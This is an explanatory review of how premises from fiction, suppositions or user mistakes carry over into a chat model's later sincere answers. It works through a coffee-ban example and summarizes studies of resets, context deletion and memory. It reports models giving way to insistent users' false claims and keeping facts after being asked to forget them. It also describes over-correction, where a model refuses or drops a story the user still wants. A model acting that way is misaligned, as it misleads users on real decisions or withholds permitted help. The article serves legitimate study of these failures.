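# Techniques for Keeping Conversational Premises Out of Sincere Answers

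## What carries over, and what a remedy must preserve

Conversations with chat models such as ChatGPT or Claude often rest on a false premise, a statement that the speakers take as given for the moment. A novelist wants a chapter set under different laws, a student asks what would have followed if a battle had gone the other way, and many users build a question on a mistaken belief. This becomes a problem when the user later asks a factual question and the old premise still shapes the answer. Techniques for preventing this include a one-line instruction to forget the premise, software that edits the conversation, and changes in how developers train the model.

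In an invented example, a user asks a chat model for a short news story that supposes the European Union has banned coffee. The model writes one in which customs officers empty suitcases at the airport. The user asks for a funnier headline, then for a quote from a minister. Then she writes, "I fly to Paris tomorrow, may I pack coffee?"

No such ban exists, so the useful answer is yes, perhaps with a mention of ordinary customs limits. The model might instead tell her to leave the coffee at home because officers will confiscate it. This is carryover, the influence of an earlier premise on the answer to a later sincere question, one the user wants answered according to how the world is. Carryover can be milder than a false answer. A model that says yes but advises her to check whether the restrictions are still in place has also carried the ban over.

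The opposite error is over-correction, in which the model refuses, doubts or drops a premise that the user still wants in force. It over-corrects if it declines to write the story because the EU has not banned coffee, or if it has the minister remind readers that coffee is legal. It also over-corrects if the user asks for one more paragraph of the story after settling her packing, and the model writes that the cafés serve espresso again.

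A premise's frame is the stretch of conversation in which the user means it to hold, and in that last case the frame is interrupted. The Paris question falls outside the coffee story, and the request for another paragraph returns to it. A remedy that looks for the point where the fiction ended and discards everything before it will get that request wrong.

The user also doesn't announce that she is stepping out of the story. The Paris question could conceivably be a line for one of the characters, but the first person, the word "tomorrow" and the sudden interest in luggage all suggest that she means it, and a human assistant would probably guess so. If she gets a real-world answer to a question about the story, she only has to send one more message, whereas a story answer to a question about the world means she misses her coffee, and the harm could be much greater if the story had concerned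 a drug interaction or a visa rule.

### Sincere and performative assertion

Two companies that make chat models have written down what they want in such cases. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the values and behavior the company intends for its Claude models. Its honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true. They do not apply to performative assertions, which both parties know do not directly express the speaker's own views. A model that writes a persuasive essay on request, lists counterarguments or plays a role may therefore produce false sentences without being dishonest.

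The minister's quote is performative, since the user asked for it and knows that nobody is claiming a ban exists. The reply to the Paris question is sincere, because she will use it to decide what to pack. The same words about a coffee ban are harmless in the quote but a falsehood in the reply, so a filter can't distinguish the two cases from the sentence alone.

Anthropic adds a case between the two. When someone asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain it without lecturing on whether tarot predicts anything, because the context makes the framework clear and the user can still ask directly what Claude thinks of tarot's predictive power. The permission to answer within a framework depends on that last condition. Carryover breaks the condition, because Claude still answers within the framework when the user asks directly.

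OpenAI (2025) takes much the same position in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public rules for how its models should behave. One worked example is close to the coffee story. A user writing a satirical article about the economy asks for made-up official statistics, and the approved reply invents an unemployment rate of 2.3 percent. OpenAI comments that this is not lying when the user has no "reasonable expectation of truth". OpenAI also wants its models to give evidence-based answers to factual questions, and to help with role-play and creative work without imposing an objective point of view on it. Carryover fails the first requirement, and over-correction fails the second.

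OpenAI also allows explicit instructions, but not implicit ones, to override the default against misleading people. This bears on the Paris question. The user explicitly asked for invented facts for a story, and treating that as permission to misinform her about her own luggage several turns later would mean reading an implicit instruction into her request.

Neither company's exemption covers a plain mistake. Suppose the user had opened with "Now that the EU has banned coffee, what can I drink in Paris?" She believes the ban is real, so the exchange isn't performative. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid stating falsehoods and to be honest even when honesty is unwelcome, which suggests Claude should tell her there is no ban.

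Both texts describe intended behavior. Anthropic concedes that training is difficult and that Claude's behavior may not always match the document. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Model Spec a "north star" and present tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow it. Experiments are needed to show how models respond when a conversation contains a premise.

### How a premise reaches a later answer

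When a user sends a message, the chat software gives the model a text called its context, which normally contains the earlier messages as well as the new one. The model generates its reply from this context and what it learned in training. So when the user asks the Paris question, the context still contains the coffee ban word for word, and only other words in the context mark it as fiction.

The model's own replies also add material about the premise to the conversation. In the example, the user mentioned the ban once. The model then wrote it into a headline, a story and a minister's quote, with details she never supplied, such as the officers and the suitcases. Deleting her request but keeping the story would leave most of the text about the ban in the conversation.

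A memory system saves information from past conversations and adds it to the context of later ones, so a premise from one chat can carry over into another. Suppose a story in which the EU bans coffee leads the system to save the note "user is worried about the EU coffee ban". A month later, the user opens a new chat and asks for a Paris packing list. The new chat includes the note but not the story, so nothing shows that the ban was fictional. Telling the model to ignore earlier messages would not obviously help either, since the note did not come from any message in this chat.

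Ordinary context can change what a model says. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model a question with nothing else in its context, gave it a task that filled the context with text, then asked the question again. In one set of tasks, models from different developers debated 30 safety queries and 30 moral dilemmas on which such models often disagree. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had switched its stated position in 54.7 percent of cases, DeepSeek V3.1 in 44.4 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B in about a quarter. When the other model tried to persuade it with relevant facts, GPT-5 switched in 72.7 percent of cases.

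The researchers also tested contexts in which nobody was trying to persuade the model. They gave models texts by or about political and historical figures, up to 80,000 words long, and asked 51 survey questions on matters such as gun control and abortion. The share of stated positions that changed after reading ranged from 6.7 percent (GPT-OSS-120B) to 27.2 percent (Grok 4), and the changes were generally towards the politics of the text. When the models did their own web research instead, the range was 1.7 to 10.8 percent. Geng and colleagues attributed the difference to the research software, which kept short excerpts and summaries, while the reading task kept whole documents. They also had the models choose actions that implied a position, and those choices shifted too, though not always by the same amount as the stated views.

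This evidence is only suggestive for the coffee case. The questions concerned moral, safety and political stances, where a good argument may be a proper reason to change one's answer. A story about a coffee ban gives no reason to think the ban exists, so any shift it causes is an error. The researchers list creative writing among the uses they did not examine. In the debates, the model's own arguments accumulated alongside its opponent's, so the figures cannot separate the two influences. Some of the switching could also be chance, since models can answer the same question differently on two tries. GPT-5's 1.7 percent after research suggests that chance plays a small part for that model on the political questions, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of the moral dilemmas.

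One of their smaller tests bears on remedies. On ten survey topics, they blanked out the sentences in the reading that were closest in meaning to the topic, up to 200 per topic, and measured the shift again. After conservative texts, Grok 4 still shifted in 83 to 90 percent of cases. After progressive texts, the figure ranged from 53 to 83 percent with no steady trend. Geng and colleagues conclude that the framing of the whole text contributes more to the shift than the passages on the topic. They picked the sentences with an automatic similarity measure, which they admit is a rough guide to relevance, so some influential passages may have survived. If the result held for fiction, cutting only the sentence that announces the ban and leaving the chicory and the emptied suitcases would achieve little.

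### Kinds of premise

The coffee ban can enter a conversation in several ways, and the right response to the Paris question depends on which.

| Kind of premise | How the coffee ban might enter | Who takes it to be true | What the model should do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | A request for a news story in which the EU has banned coffee | Nobody | Keep it inside the story and ignore it outside |
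| Supposition | "Suppose the EU banned coffee. What would happen to Italian cafés?" | Nobody | Keep it while the exercise lasts |
| Mistaken claim | "Now that the EU has banned coffee, what can I drink in Paris?" | The user | Correct it |
| Model's guess | Asked why a Paris shop cancelled a coffee order, the model suggests an import ban | Nobody for certain; the model offered it as likely | Drop it when later details rule it out |
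| Stored belief | A saved note from an old chat that the user thinks coffee is illegal in the EU | Perhaps the user, at the time | Check that it was sincere and still holds |

A point granted for the sake of argument behaves much like a supposition, with the added wrinkle that the user may half believe it.

Most experiments on remedies use mistaken claims, early guesses or stored beliefs, and there are good reasons to doubt that their results apply to fiction. A user's claim is at least weak evidence. She may have read this morning's news, which the model has not, so moving a little towards her view can be reasonable. A claim also brings social pressure, because correcting it means contradicting the user, and models tend to agree with the people they talk to, which researchers call sycophancy. Answering the Paris question truthfully contradicts nobody. Training a model to resist users' false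 claims might therefore do nothing for the coffee story, or make the model worse at writing it.

Testing only mistaken claims also makes over-correction almost impossible to detect, though it can show how much carryover a remedy removes. Nobody wants to keep a mistaken claim once it has been discovered, so a remedy that erases it entirely looks perfect. The same remedy applied to the coffee story would destroy the user's work.

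A model's guess comes with the reasoning around it, and later steps often depend on it, so withdrawing the guess means redoing those steps. A stored belief usually no longer has its original context. Unlike a premise from a story, it may also have become outdated since the system saved it, as happens with addresses and diets.

Fiction could make it easier or harder for a model to keep a premise out of its sincere answers. A request for a story clearly labels the premise as fiction, which ought to help. But a story also surrounds the premise with pages of consistent detail, and the masking test gives some reason to worry that this makes separation harder.

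### The clean baseline

The baseline for measuring how much a premise has carried over is the same model's answer to the same question with no earlier premise in its context. For the coffee example, that means opening a new chat with memory switched off and asking only whether one may pack coffee for Paris. Geng and colleagues get this baseline by asking their first question in an empty context.

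Carryover should be measured against the model's answers in fresh chats rather than against the truth, because a model may be wrong about customs rules even without the premise, and a remedy for carryover cannot be expected to fix that. The comparison needs more than one fresh chat because answers vary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model warns about a ban in 2 of 100 fresh chats, in 30 of 100 chats after the news story, and in 10 of 100 after the story and a remedy. The story added 28 percentage points of carryover, and the remedy removed 20 of them. Counting all 10 of the remaining warnings as carryover would wrongly attribute 2 of those points to the premise. The hysteresis gap, a measure used in later work, applies the same kind of subtraction to a wrong answer that someone argued for earlier in the conversation.

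Matching the baseline is still not enough. A model that refused to write the coffee story would match it exactly, and so would software that erased the whole conversation before the Paris question. That software would also erase anything the user had said earlier about her real situation, for example that she is flying from Brazil with two kilos of beans as a wedding present. The remark is true, she wants it kept, and it may affect the customs answer. An adequate test therefore needs questions inside the frame as well as outside it, and a way of scoring both errors together.

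The remedies act at different points along these routes. A verbal reset is an instruction to ignore or forget earlier turns, which stay in the model's context. Context removal deletes or rewrites those turns so that the model no longer reads the premise. The model can ask a clarifying question, or someone can label the premise as fiction when it first appears. A premise record lists which premises are in force, tentative or withdrawn. For premises that persist after the chat, designers can filter what a memory system saves and uses, and users can delete what it has saved. Developers can train the model on conversations that contain wrong or withdrawn premises.

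## Asking the model to forget compared with removing the earlier turns

The easiest remedy for carryover is a verbal reset. Before the user asks about her luggage, she can type "Forget the coffee story and tell me what is really true." Removing the earlier turns takes more effort, but it leaves the model nothing to disregard. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, compared the two approaches on the same questions and models. The premise in that experiment was a user's mistaken claim, so the results apply to stories and suppositions only by analogy.

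### A user who insists on a wrong answer

Shnaidman tested seven small open-weight models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2). Each model answered 500 questions from each of two multiple-choice tests. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, such as whether toads are frogs. MMLU-Pro has harder questions from many subjects, including law and physics. For each question, a program picked one wrong option at random before any model had answered, and the simulated user pressed for that option with every model.

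The user pressed the model in three messages. In the first, the user said a wrong option "might be" the answer and asked the model to reconsider. In the second, the user was "pretty sure" of it. In the third, the user said the option was definitely correct and told the model to answer accordingly. Each message repeated the question, and the model answered it again. When the experiment kept this history, the user suggested in a fourth message that the model "maybe" ignore the earlier preference, before the user or the software applied the remedy under test. By then the model had answered the same question at least four times.

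A model computes a probability for every possible next word before it writes one. For the last question, Shnaidman's scoring software read the probabilities of the option letters and rescaled them to add up to 1, instead of waiting for a written answer. The same conversation always yields the same probabilities, apart from tiny rounding differences, so these results have almost none of the chance variation between tries that makes some of Geng and colleagues' figures harder to interpret.

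### The hysteresis gap

Physicists speak of hysteresis when a system's state depends on what happened to it earlier, as when iron stays magnetic after someone takes the magnet away. Shnaidman uses the word for a model that still leans towards a wrong answer after the user has stopped pressing for it. The measure is the hysteresis gap:

$$\Delta_i^{\rho} = p_i^{\rho}(w_i) - p_i^{\text{clean}}(w_i)$$

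Here $w_i$ is the wrong option that the user advocated on question $i$, and $\rho$ is the remedy. The first term is the probability the model gives that option after the remedy, and the second is its probability at the clean baseline, so a gap of zero means full recovery.

On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B gave the chosen wrong option an average probability of 0.081 in a fresh conversation and 0.971 after the third pressing message. A message asking it to reset the conversation and answer from factual knowledge only lowered the probability to 0.343, still 0.262 above the fresh-conversation level. The reset therefore removed about 70 percent of the 0.890 that pressure had added. After the reset, the wrong option was still the model's top choice on 35.4 percent of the questions, and the model failed 38.7 percent of the questions it had answered correctly in a fresh conversation.

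Averaged over all the models and both tests, the wrong option had a probability of about 0.85 under pressure, 0.404 after the reset and 0.101 in a fresh conversation. The reset therefore removed roughly three-fifths of the carryover. The average conceals a wide spread in the gaps:

| Model | Gap after reset, TruthfulQA | Gap after reset, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.499 | 0.634 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.011 | 0.262 |
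| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.037 | 0.272 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.247 | 0.659 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.058 | 0.182 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.481 | 0.734 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.009 | 0.274 |

A plain request to forget came close to working for four of the seven models on TruthfulQA, but left a substantial gap in all seven on MMLU-Pro. The models know less of the MMLU-Pro material, so they may accept a user's claim about it more readily, though Shnaidman did not test that explanation. The two smallest models did badly on both tests, but larger models were not always better, as Qwen2.5-14B did no better than the 7B version.

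A small average gap can also hide changes in individual answers that offset each other. Qwen2.5-7B has a gap of only 0.011 on TruthfulQA, but of the 500 questions, it answered 51 correctly in a fresh conversation and incorrectly after the pressure and reset. Another 34 changed from incorrect to correct.

### Nine remedies and fourteen pairs

Shnaidman tried nine remedies. For eight of them, the main result is how many of the fourteen pairs (one model on one test) returned to the clean baseline. A pair counted only if the gap was within 0.025 of zero, accuracy was at most one percentage point below the clean figure, and the probability of the right answer was at most 0.025 below its clean value. Two further conditions checked that the model had not simply become less decided between the options.

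| Remedy | What the model has in its context | Pairs restored, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reset | The whole conversation, then a request to ignore the earlier preference | 2 |
| User retraction | The whole conversation, then the user's admission that the claim was wrong | 2 |
| System reset | The whole conversation, with a warning about user pressure among the developer's standing instructions | 2 |
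| Self-verification | The whole conversation, then a request to check the options before answering | 3 |
| Neutral summary | A short note that some options came up and that no user claim counts as evidence | 11 |
| Factual reconstruction | A form with the question, no verified evidence and the user's claims excluded | 12 |
| Fresh deletion | The question alone | 14 |
| Truncation | The question and a leftover request to reset | 14 |
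| Trusted evidence | The whole conversation, then evidence for the right answer | Outside this count |

The first four remedies are verbal resets, and none restored more than three pairs. More forceful wording hardly helped, and the count stayed at two even when the user said that the earlier claim was incorrect. For the two Gemma models, the system reset was weaker than its name suggests. Their chat format has no separate place for system instructions, so the software had to paste the warning into the user's last message.

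The counts understate what the resets achieved, since a reset that removes 70 percent of the carryover and one that removes none both count as failures. The count of two for the ordinary reset is also slightly puzzling. Only Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, both on TruthfulQA, have gaps within 0.025 of zero, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 3.4 points of accuracy, which should disqualify it and leave one pair. Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA would be the second if the rule allowed negative gaps, and arguably it should, because a user is no worse off when the pressed answer has become less likely than it was at the start. Either way, the ordinary reset failed the strict standard almost everywhere.

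Other ways of wording the request to forget might work better. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes final answers that keep traces of an interpretation the user has already corrected, but telling the model to roll back and rebuild its answer has worked for that kind of premise.

### Why deletion could hardly fail

Fresh deletion restored every pair because the experiment defines success as matching the clean baseline. With the history gone, the model reads exactly the same input as in the baseline, so its probabilities are identical and the gap must be zero. Shnaidman therefore treats deletion as an upper bound and does not propose it as a product feature. The truncation result is slightly more informative, because the model still reads an instruction to ignore preferences that no longer appear. Truncation's perfect score means that this leftover instruction does no harm.

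The contrast still helps identify the cause. The questions, options and models were the same throughout, and only the conversation differed, so the leftover preference for the wrong answer must have come from the text in the context, not from the models losing the facts. It doesn't follow that deletion beats every other remedy in use, because the earlier turns contained a false claim and the model's answers, but no information that a user might want later, such as the coffee drinker's remark about her wedding beans.

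Shnaidman presents the neutral summary and the factual reconstruction as more practical. But both were fixed texts that the experimenter wrote in advance, the same for every question, so no model had to summarize an actual conversation. Neither text names the option that the user pressed, so a remembered claim cannot explain why three pairs failed with the summary and two failed with the reconstruction. Small changes in wording must have moved their probabilities outside the tolerances. A model summarizing a real conversation would have a harder job, because it would have to recognize which statements were premises and leave them out while keeping the beans.

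Chat software could remove the earlier turns temporarily, hiding the coffee story while the model answers the Paris question and restoring it when the user asks for another paragraph. The user could then continue the hypothetical, provided the software could tell which of the two requests was sincere. In Shnaidman's experiment, every remedy is followed by one last factual question, so the user never returns to the old premise.

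### Removing the pressure one turn at a time

To test how much text must be removed, Shnaidman took five pairs with large gaps and removed the pressing messages in stages, always ending with the same reset. The average gap was 0.462 with the full history, 0.408 without the most forceful message, and 0.278 without the two most forceful. It fell to 0.001 only when all three were removed.

The mildest message, in which the user only thinks the answer might be the wrong option, was therefore enough to sustain 60 percent of the gap. Shnaidman chose five pairs with large gaps for this test, so the sizes are not typical of all fourteen, but the pattern held in each of the five. This is a problem for software that would remove only the most emphatic statement of a premise. Geng and colleagues' masking test had a similar result.

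A premise can also survive in the model's replies. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) gives the example of a user who tells a model that she lives in Paris and later wants that fact gone. Deleting her statement and the model's acknowledgement is not enough, because later replies still contain details from which a reader could work out the city. Ohrimenko also shows ChatGPT using a fact again right after being asked to forget it. These single demonstrations give no failure rate, and the premise is a true personal detail, but they show both halves of Shnaidman's contrast in a commercial product.

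Under Ohrimenko's rule for proper deletion, any reply the model wrote with the deleted message in its context must also be deleted, because it may contain something of that message. The same applies to any later reply written with one of those replies in its context. In an ordinary chat, where the model reads all the earlier turns each time, this means deleting every reply since the premise appeared. In the coffee conversation, the rule would remove the request for the story, the story, the headline and the minister's quote, along with any sensible advice the model had since given about the Brazilian beans. The user's own remark about the beans would remain.

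### An answer key in the context

The ninth remedy keeps the entire history and adds a block of text marked as trusted evidence. Averaged over the fourteen pairs, accuracy was 0.368 after an ordinary reset and 0.929 with the evidence. The model chose the user's wrong option on 4.3 percent of questions, down from 41.2 percent, and the gap fell from 0.303 to −0.055, which is below the clean baseline.

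However, the evidence came from the tests' own reference answers, so the model was reading something close to an answer key. In a fresh conversation, Qwen2.5-7B answered 42.4 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, and none of the models did much better. With the evidence, the average was 90.3 percent. Removing the influence of the false claim could not by itself raise a model to twice its score in a fresh conversation. Shnaidman calls the condition an oracle, meaning that it relies on information no real system would have, and offers it as proof that good evidence can outweigh an old claim in the context.

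A chat model with web search could look up the EU's customs rules before answering the Paris question, and those rules would probably outweigh a comic story about confiscated coffee. But the model would first have to recognize that the question needed a search. Software that added the real rules whenever coffee came up would tend to over-correct, making the fictional minister quote actual regulations.

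### Mentioning a falsehood and pressing it

Shnaidman ran controls for several simpler explanations of the gap after a reset. One was that long conversations confuse small models whatever they contain, but a neutral conversation of the same length left a gap of −0.007. Another was that repeated confidence locks a model into bad answers, but when the user pressed for the correct option instead, the model gave it a probability of 0.755 after the reset. A third was that the models already considered the chosen wrong answers likely. But for the least likely third of those answers, the probability rose from about 0.0001 in a fresh conversation to 0.23 after pressure and a reset.

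Shnaidman shuffled the letters at the last question to test whether the models were only repeating a letter such as "B". The smallest Qwen model, the only one tested this way, picked the old letter about as often as chance would predict. It chose the old answer's text under its new letter on 55 percent of TruthfulQA questions and 60 percent of MMLU-Pro questions. Before the shuffle, it had chosen the pressed option on 73 and 81 percent, so some of the effect depended on the familiar layout.

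The control that matters most for fiction replaced the insistent user with an opening sentence that briefly mentioned the wrong option. When the sentence said that some people mention the option when discussing the question, the gap after the usual reset was 0.165. The gap was 0.072 when the sentence described the option as unsupported or incorrect, and 0.046 when it quoted an earlier user's claim and added that the claim should not count as evidence. An insistent user produced a gap of 0.303 over the same questions.

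Nobody presses the model to believe in the coffee ban, so these figures give some reason to expect less carryover from a story than from an insistent user. But even after a neutral mention, the models chose the wrong option on 27.7 percent of questions, compared with 9.9 percent when nothing came before the reset.

The comparison also changes several things at once. The insistent user sent three messages, while the mention took one sentence. Under pressure, the model usually gave the wrong answer itself, but after a mention it gave a scripted reply promising to rely on factual knowledge. Any of these differences might explain the smaller gap. A story has no insistence but a lot of repetition, and the model writes most of it. It may fall between the two conditions or outside them, and finding out would take an experiment with actual fiction.

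The last question also differs. Shnaidman's models were asked the same question repeatedly, so a model could easily match its earlier answers, whereas the coffee user asks about packing for the first time. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports that behaviors such as sycophancy and hallucination tend to persist once they appear in a conversation, and that this persistence weakens when the conversation moves between unrelated topics. The packing question is new but related to the coffee story, so the finding is only partly reassuring.

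### The user's words and the model's own

The history in Shnaidman's experiment contains both the user's claims and the model's wrong answers to them, and Shnaidman acknowledges that the design cannot separate their effects. This matters because, if the model's own answers cause the problem, software could delete only those and keep the user's messages, including the ones about her real plans.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, separately tested the effect of the model's own earlier replies. They took conversations in which a user revealed the requirements of a task a few at a time, then replayed the user's messages with each earlier reply replaced by the single word "Acknowledged." They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 rose by 0.027. On a smaller set, the gain was 0.069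 with the single word and 0.068 with the word repeated to match the length of the original reply, so a shorter context did not explain the improvement.

Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7 percent of these conversations, but replacing the reply made no difference at 57.6 percent of the positions they tried. A few replies seem to cause most of the harm, and nobody knows beforehand which ones they are. The premises were the model's guesses about an incomplete task, and the user never claimed anything false. The small average gain therefore does not show what would happen if the deleted replies had repeated a falsehood under pressure.

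*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traces most failures in long multi-turn tasks to the model's previous responses, and *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tries leaving those responses out of ordinary chats. To settle whether those responses also cause failures when a user presses a mistaken claim, Shnaidman's design would need a simple extra condition that keeps the user's messages and blanks the model's answers.

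### Whether newer models recover better

Shnaidman tested seven models released in 2023 and 2024, the largest of which is far smaller than the systems most people now use. The models had to reply with a single letter, with no room to reason. Shnaidman also tried open-ended questions, found weaker results that varied more from model to model, and left them for later work. This seriously limits what the results show about chat, where a model would answer the Paris question with a paragraph.

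Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the leading models of 2026, and related studies give mixed evidence about what it might find. Newer models still give way to users. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle images as well as text. A plain statement from the user produced sycophantic answers in 57.91 percent of cases on average, and pressure over several turns produced them in 51.69 percent. These figures don't measure how quickly the models recover afterwards.

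Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, come closer to the situation in a story, because nobody in their main experiment argues with the model. They had models choose between a cautious and a less cautious action, with and without first reading a short account of something going well or badly. GPT-5.6 Sol took the less cautious action about half the time without an account, and almost never after reading about defects, delays or shortages. The same kind of text lowered Claude Opus 4.7's rate by 40 percentage points. These choices had no correct answer, so a shift towards caution is not obviously an error. The researchers also asked five open-weight models to judge false claims about wind energy. Passages about everyday life, which offered no evidence on the subject, raised acceptance of the false claims by 14 points more than acceptance of true ones.

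The same researchers tried reminding the open-weight models to evaluate the material critically. This reduced the effect of the bad-news accounts by about 37 percent but did not reduce the effect of the good-news ones. Qwen3-32B shifted more with its reasoning mode switched on, and it could note in its written reasoning that the account was weak evidence and still base its recommendation on it. The researchers did not run these tests on GPT-5.6 or Claude, so it is unknown whether a reminder works better on them.

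Requests to forget also fail in longer histories. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 50 long simulated dialogues in which a user asks the assistant to forget personal facts, and scored each against a copy of the dialogue without the request. They tested six memory systems and models working from the full history. No system passed on more than 1.5 percent of the requests. Their test is far stricter than the traveller in the coffee example needs, because the fact must stay hidden under role-play, leading questions and attempts to trick the model, and unrelated memories must remain intact. A model that gave the traveller correct packing advice but could still recall the coffee story would fail, even though the advice met the traveller's needs.

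Xie and colleagues also cite ICF-Bench (Qian and colleagues, 2026), a test closer to her case that measures whether a model can selectively suppress distracting information within a single session. Even the strongest models failed to suppress a substantial part of it.

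## Answering ordinary chats from a shortened history

Deleting the history restored every model in Shnaidman's experiment, but that history contained nothing a user would miss. Ordinary chats contain drafts, corrections and personal details that later questions depend on. Some deployed assistants shorten these chats anyway, mainly because long contexts are slow and expensive. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex clear old tool outputs or summarize the early turns when the context window runs out of space.

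Several studies from 2026 examine whether shortening the history also improves the answers. Most of the premises in these studies are the model's own guesses and mistakes, which it repeats in later replies. None of them tests whether a fictional premise carries over into answers to sincere questions.

### How much of a chat the next answer needs

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* describes an experiment on 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges. They came from the public collections WildChat and ShareLM and covered mathematics, coding, science, business, education and creative writing. GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models answered each user message after the first, using either the full history or one of four shorter versions.

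GPT-5 then compared each reply with the same model's full-history reply on quality and whether it stayed on topic. The researchers used a fairly lenient test, counting a condition as comparable if it did at least as well statistically, or if the margin of error for its win rate came within 10 percentage points of the other's.

| What the model reads besides the new message | Comparable quality, models of 4 | Comparable on topic, models of 4 |
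|---|---|---|
| The user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 | 4 |
| The most recent exchange only | 3 | 4 |
| The user's messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The summaries worked best, often outperforming the full history, and they made new replies about a quarter shorter. Models that could read their old replies in full tended to repeat themselves.

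Short histories do so well partly because many messages hardly depend on what came before. GPT-5 classified 36.4 percent of the user messages as new requests that a model could answer from the message alone. Another 30.5 percent were follow-ups with concrete feedback, such as asking for Python instead of Java, and 33.1 percent were follow-ups without it, such as "Reflect on your response."

Omitting the model's earlier replies made little difference on new requests, even for Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2, the two models it harmed overall. On follow-ups, replies generated without that history won only about 40 percent of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and about 30 percent for GPT-5.2. Deleting the entire history clearly harmed all four models.

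The Paris question would count as a new request, so dropping the story at that point should do the user little harm. But three of the four shortened histories would still contain something about the coffee ban. Omitting the replies removes the customs officers and the suitcases but keeps her request for a story about the ban. Keeping only the last exchange could be worse, because it would keep the minister's quote but drop the request that marked it as fiction.

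The researchers also looked for what they call context pollution, in which something from an earlier reply wrongly shapes a later one. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge, flagged it in 14.3 percent of 729 GPT-5.2 replies. In one case from another model, a user moved a story to a new location and the model confused the new location with the old one. In another, a model invented a fact about a novel and kept repeating it.

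When the researchers replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 flagged cases in the three most common categories disappeared. This is partly true by definition, since a model can't repeat a mistake that is no longer in its input, but the test shows that length alone did not cause the errors.

They then trained a filter to predict, for each new message, whether the model needs its old replies. With the filter, the model kept over 99 percent of its full-history performance while using 87 percent of the text. The saving is modest, and the filter's predictions were weak (its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.61). But the filter decides again at each message, so replies it leaves out for one answer can return for the next.

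### Rebuilding the conversation from the user's messages

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes a more elaborate method called AC3, which needs no training. Before the assistant replies, a second model, the analyser, reads only the user's messages and the developer's standing instructions, and writes a specification of what the user wants. Where a later message changes an earlier one, it keeps the later version. It then reads the whole conversation and lists which parts of the assistant's work fit the specification and which conflict with it.

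The software can use this analysis in several ways:

- Augment adds the analysis to the conversation and leaves everything else in place.
- Reset replaces the conversation with a fixed form that contains the specification, the work the analyser approved and the user's latest message.
- Rewrite asks a model to compose a new, restructured version of the conversation.
- Gated Reset is Reset with limits. It leaves the first one or two user turns alone and acts at most three times in a conversation.

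Reset and Rewrite change nothing unless the analyser has found a problem. The method requires two to three extra model calls for every turn it analyses. Reset uses fewer calls than Rewrite because it only fills in a form, which takes no further call.

How well these methods work depends on which turns contain the needed information. The table gives GPT-5.4's scores, in percent, on three tests with simulated users. In Lost in Conversation, the user reveals a complete task piece by piece, so the user's messages contain everything needed. In CollabLLM, the user starts with a vague request and develops it together with the assistant. In tau2-bench, a customer-service agent runs diagnostic tools to fix a phone problem, and the results appear only in the agent's own turns.

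| Test | Full history | Assistant's turns omitted | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation (hard cases) | 60.4 | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| CollabLLM | 55.0 | 60.0 | 62.5 |
| tau2-bench | 68.4 | 0.0 | 57.9 (Gated Reset) |

The CollabLLM differences are at most three problems out of 40. The zero on tau2-bench is real and recurred with every model tested. Without its earlier turns, the agent kept repeating the same lookups until it ran out of steps. Gated Reset avoided the collapse, but no version of AC3 beat leaving the history unchanged.

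The researchers picked the Lost in Conversation cases because models often failed them, which can exaggerate a remedy's effect. They therefore ran GPT-5.4 mini on all 107 database tasks. It solved 56.1 percent with the full history, 69.2 percent with its own replies removed and 75.7 percent with Reset. With summaries from an ordinary summarizer told to preserve the content, it solved between 47.7 and 53.3 percent, no better than with the full history. In 340 summaries, the summarizer never flagged an error by the assistant.

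That seems to conflict with the success of one-sentence summaries in real chats. A likely explanation is that the database summarizer had to keep the details, including the wrong ones, while a single sentence has no room for them. A summary of the coffee story that kept every detail would also keep the ban.

On real technical conversations from WildChat, GPT-5-mini preferred Gated Reset's reply to the full-history reply in 83.8 percent of comparisons, and to the reply with the assistant's turns omitted in 86.1 percent. GPT-5-mini both wrote and judged these replies. A DeepSeek model agreed with its verdicts on 87.5 percent of a sample. But on another set of replies, GPT-5-mini preferred Reset while three other judges, including GPT-5, preferred simply omitting the assistant's turns. The WildChat result is weak evidence until people have rated the replies.

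The most useful finding for designers is that the analyser's benefit mostly vanished when the researchers let it read the assistant's replies while writing the specification. With Augment, accuracy fell from 80 to 40 percent on mathematics and from 53 to 11 percent on code, below the scores with no remedy. Asking the analyser to rely only on what the user had said did not close the gap. These are single runs on about 20 problems each, but they agree with Shnaidman's results on verbal resets. Here, the analyser failed to disregard the replies even though its only job was to check them.

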